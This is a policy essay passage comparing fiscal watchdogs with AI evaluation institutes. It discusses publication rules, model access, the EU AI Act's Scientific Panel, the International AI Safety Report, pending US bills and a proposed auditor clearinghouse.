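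The right to publish has better support than most of the other protections. The OECD recommends that watchdogs publish their reports in full, in their own name and on dates set in advance. The OBR's independence let Hughes correct misleading stories about its forecast in November 2025, whereas the American centre had no legal protection when officials reportedly told it to stop publishing. Kwarteng got around the OBR's right because he controlled when a forecast was due. An AI institute's deadline should therefore run from the end of a test or the release of a model, not from a minister's request. A right to publish doesn't help when staff fail to see the dangers, as happened at the IMF.

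A legal right of access to models is just as important, because without it developers could punish an embarrassing report by withdrawing access. The OECD wants the law to guarantee "full access to all relevant information in a timely manner", with safeguards such as security clearances. The OBR's experience suggests adding a duty to volunteer information. AI developers would then have to report their own worrying test results as well as hand over the model.

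The EU already has some of these powers. On 29 August 2026, its AI Office sent developers of general-purpose models the first formal requests for information under the AI Act, including questions about independent evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Under the Act's code of practice, developers of the riskiest models are also expected to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). But a foreign law on access can't stop the US government from telling American developers to hold a model back.

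Freedom to test alternative policies is the most controversial protection. The OECD says that fiscal watchdogs should stay out of "normative policy-making" to avoid looking partisan. The CBO compares policies without recommending one, though it has a large staff. The OBR is not allowed to compare policies, yet it has still ridiculed the government's spending plans. The freedom is therefore useful but not essential for giving a blunt warning.

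For AI, a comparison could be simple. Suppose an institute has 30 days to test each new model before release, and over two years it finds 40 serious weaknesses. Developers fix 24 of them before release and another ten in the following month. The institute could then report that a 60-day period would have kept ten more weaknesses out of released models and delayed each model by a month. Ministers would still decide whether the delay was worth it.

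### Replies and outside reviews

No case here shows that a duty to reply changed a policy. The UK Treasury has to answer the OBR's report on long-term risks within a year, and its answers have become much shorter. A year is far too long for AI, because models change within months. A 30-day deadline would be more sensible, and the government should have to state which findings it accepts, what it will do and by when. The main benefit of a written reply is that legislators can question ministers about it.

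The IMF's inquiry into its failure before 2008 is the strongest argument for outside review, because it found signs of self-censorship that nobody could have found in the published reports. But it came years too late to help, and the evaluators answered to the same Board that had overseen the failure. The OECD suggests several kinds of external evaluation, including review by a similar institution abroad. British and American testers could review each other's work, but the US government briefly asked companies to withhold models from AISI, which suggests that politics could interrupt these reviews too. Reviewers would need security clearance and should examine both published and unpublished findings each year.

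### Where the fiscal comparison weakens

An AI developer can avoid evaluation by declining to share a model or by releasing it elsewhere first, whereas a finance ministry cannot avoid an audit by moving tax receipts abroad. Evaluation institutes therefore have to stay independent of companies as well as governments. An institute that relies on governments for protection against companies, or the reverse, may become dependent on its protector.

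AI findings can also be more dangerous to publish than fiscal ones. A gloomy borrowing forecast may unsettle investors, but an AI evaluation could help someone attack a hospital's computers. The OECD advises that full transparency gives a watchdog its greatest protection, but AI institutes would need more exceptions than fiscal watchdogs do, and every exception gives a government an excuse for secrecy. Fiscal watchdogs can also agree on release dates months ahead, while an evaluation of a model may be obsolete by the next scheduled date.

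Staff can also have conflicts of interest. Transformer notes that the American centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. His experience is an advantage, but testers who hope to return to industry have a reason not to offend a future employer. Economists change jobs too, but a budget office does not usually test the products of the few companies that could hire its staff. The OECD recommends strict conflict-of-interest rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", because companies pay much more. A long ban on returning to industry would discourage these recruits. It would be more practical to bar testers from evaluating former employers and to publish their financial interests.

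Finally, fiscal forecasters can build a reputation by being right, because the government eventually publishes the deficit. But if an AI institute warns that a model could help criminals and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, the warning may have led to a fix, or the institute may have been wrong. The institute could still make some forecasts that everyone can check, such as whether any open-weight model will pass a particular cyber test within six months. If it makes ten predictions with 70% confidence, about seven should come true. A record of such forecasts would take years to build, and it would measure the institute's judgement about capabilities better than its judgement about harm.

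### A publication rule, worked through

Suppose a law sets a threshold at completing 20 of a fixed set of 40 simulated attacks on company networks, and an institute finds that a new model completes 26. One possible rule would separate the fact that the model crossed the threshold from details that might help an attacker.

| Day | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The institute confirms the result and sends the full report to the developer, ministers and a committee of the legislature | Institute |
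| 2 | It publishes a notice naming the model and the threshold | Institute, without anyone's permission |
| 75 | Deadline for the developer, a minister or the institute to request more secrecy, with reasons | – |
| 90 | The institute publishes the full report, or the secrecy continues for up to 60 days | Independent panel |
| 150 | The institute publishes the report, or the panel hears a new request | Independent panel |

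The panel might consist of a retired judge and two security-cleared experts, appointed by the legislature rather than a minister. It could keep a particular passage secret for longer, such as working attack instructions, and release everything else. It would publish the length of each extension and a general reason for it. If the panel failed to decide in time, the institute would publish a version without the attack instructions, so that a government couldn't keep the whole report secret by leaving the panel's seats empty.

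Criminals might learn from even the short notice which model to try. If the developer has not released the model, criminals can't use it yet, and the notice warns customers before they depend on it. For a model already on sale, the two days give the developer time for an emergency fix. Open-weight models are harder because nobody can recall downloaded copies, so the panel might reasonably keep the details secret for much longer.

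A threshold also gives developers a reason to aim just below it, as Dutch parties did with the CPB's arrows. The institute could discourage this by publishing every model's score after 90 days, including scores below the threshold. If a rule like this had covered the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, the public would have learned of the finding within days, and the details would have been due on 10 September.

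### The EU's scientific panel

The EU comes closest to giving outside experts a formal right to warn. On 1 June 2026 it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 people, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). If members suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, they can issue a "qualified alert", as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

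1. Members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. A simple majority has to approve it, which means 31 votes on a full panel.
3. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, for example by demanding information or testing the model, or to close the alert. It can ask the panel for more evidence, and the two weeks begin only when the alert is complete.

If at least a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse the request.

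The most common complaint has been about expertise. Zenner (2025) objected in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national quotas would make it harder to choose people who understand advanced models. Each member state was to have at least one expert, and 80% of the panel had to come from the EU and a few neighbouring countries. But the regulation waives the national minimum if no suitable candidate applies, and hundreds of people applied for the 60 places.

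Dependence on the Commission is a more serious weakness. The Commission appoints the experts for renewable terms of only two years, and the AI Office helps to run their secretariat. The regulation provides payment for tasks that the office requests, but not for alerts the experts start themselves. It requires the office to give reasons for refusing a request for documents, but not for closing an alert. It also requires the panel's opinions and recommendations to be published, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but does not mention publishing alerts. Still, an official who ignores a written warning from 31 experts could face serious blame if something later goes wrong. The panel is too new for anyone to know whether that is enough. Its alerts also concern particular models, so it has no comparable procedure for warning that the AI Act itself is failing.

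### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and around a hundred experts summarise research on what AI can do, what the risks are and how to reduce them. Advisers nominated by governments comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say. AISI supplies the secretariat, so the report still relies on one government for practical support.

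The main objections to the International AI Safety Report are that it deliberately recommends no policies and that the research it summarises may be months old. Its defenders can reply that governments with very different policies would not sponsor a report that told them what to do. Two shorter updates, issued in late 2025 between the January 2025 and February 2026 editions, have also partly reduced the delay. But the report comes with no right to test unreleased models, so it can put an institute's findings in context but cannot replace them. The IMF's record is also a reason not to assume that having many government sponsors makes experts frank about the most powerful ones.

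### Bills in Congress

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to establish the American testing centre in law. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, had argued that it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

The bill would give the centre limited permanence. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version dated three days before the vote, the commerce secretary would appoint the director without a fixed term or the Senate's consent. The director "may" publish evaluations, but the bill does not explicitly bar superiors from stopping publication. The centre could not publish information from a developer without its consent, and testing would remain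 voluntary. The whole section would expire after five years.

Two of the bill's provisions are more promising. The director would have to assess whether companies were adopting voluntary standards and what was stopping them, which is close to evaluating whether the government's policy works. The director could also send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. But the bill does not require anyone to publish these assessments or reply to them.

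Committee members argued mostly about money. The bill authorises $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte wanted $100 million but withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman agreed that the figure should rise but did not want to endanger the bill. His caution is reasonable for funding, which Congress can add later, but less convincing for the centre's freedom to publish, because a law that leaves superiors free to silence the centre might make people think it more independent than it is. Some lawmakers have also discussed moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, whose main job is economic growth, according to Transformer.

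The draft Great American AI Act would go further. It would authorise $100 million a year but stop states from regulating the development of the most advanced models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

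The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make testing compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to models before release. The agency would have 30 days to test a model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model anyway if the government missed the deadline. The bill would solve the problem of access by giving the work to an intelligence agency, which is used to keeping its findings secret. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Congress could accept that and still require the NSA to share its results with a civilian centre that has a right to publish.

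Democrats won both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it still unclear what they would do about AI. Any bill that the old Congress does not pass by early January will have to start again.

### A clearinghouse for auditors

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to rely less on a single government office. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and decide which auditor examines each model. At present, AI companies test their own models or choose the outside firm that does. Under the proposal, a participating company that disliked an auditor's strict report couldn't choose a different auditor for its next model.

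This addresses a conflict of interest that already worried people who commented on a US government report. They feared that auditors would become captive to the companies that hired them, according to NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024). A president who wanted to suppress a finding would also have to pressure several private firms instead of giving one instruction to the Commerce Department.

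But the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to opt in. Congress could address this by making membership a condition of selling models to the government, which is a large customer. Protecting the clearinghouse itself would be harder. If court rulings have made federal agencies easier for a president to control, as the federation argues, a president could also control the agency that accredits the auditors. An auditor that fears losing its accreditation may be as cautious as a civil servant who fears losing her job. A privately run fund, like the one Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes, would be more independent of the White House, but it would need other safeguards against the companies that paid into it.
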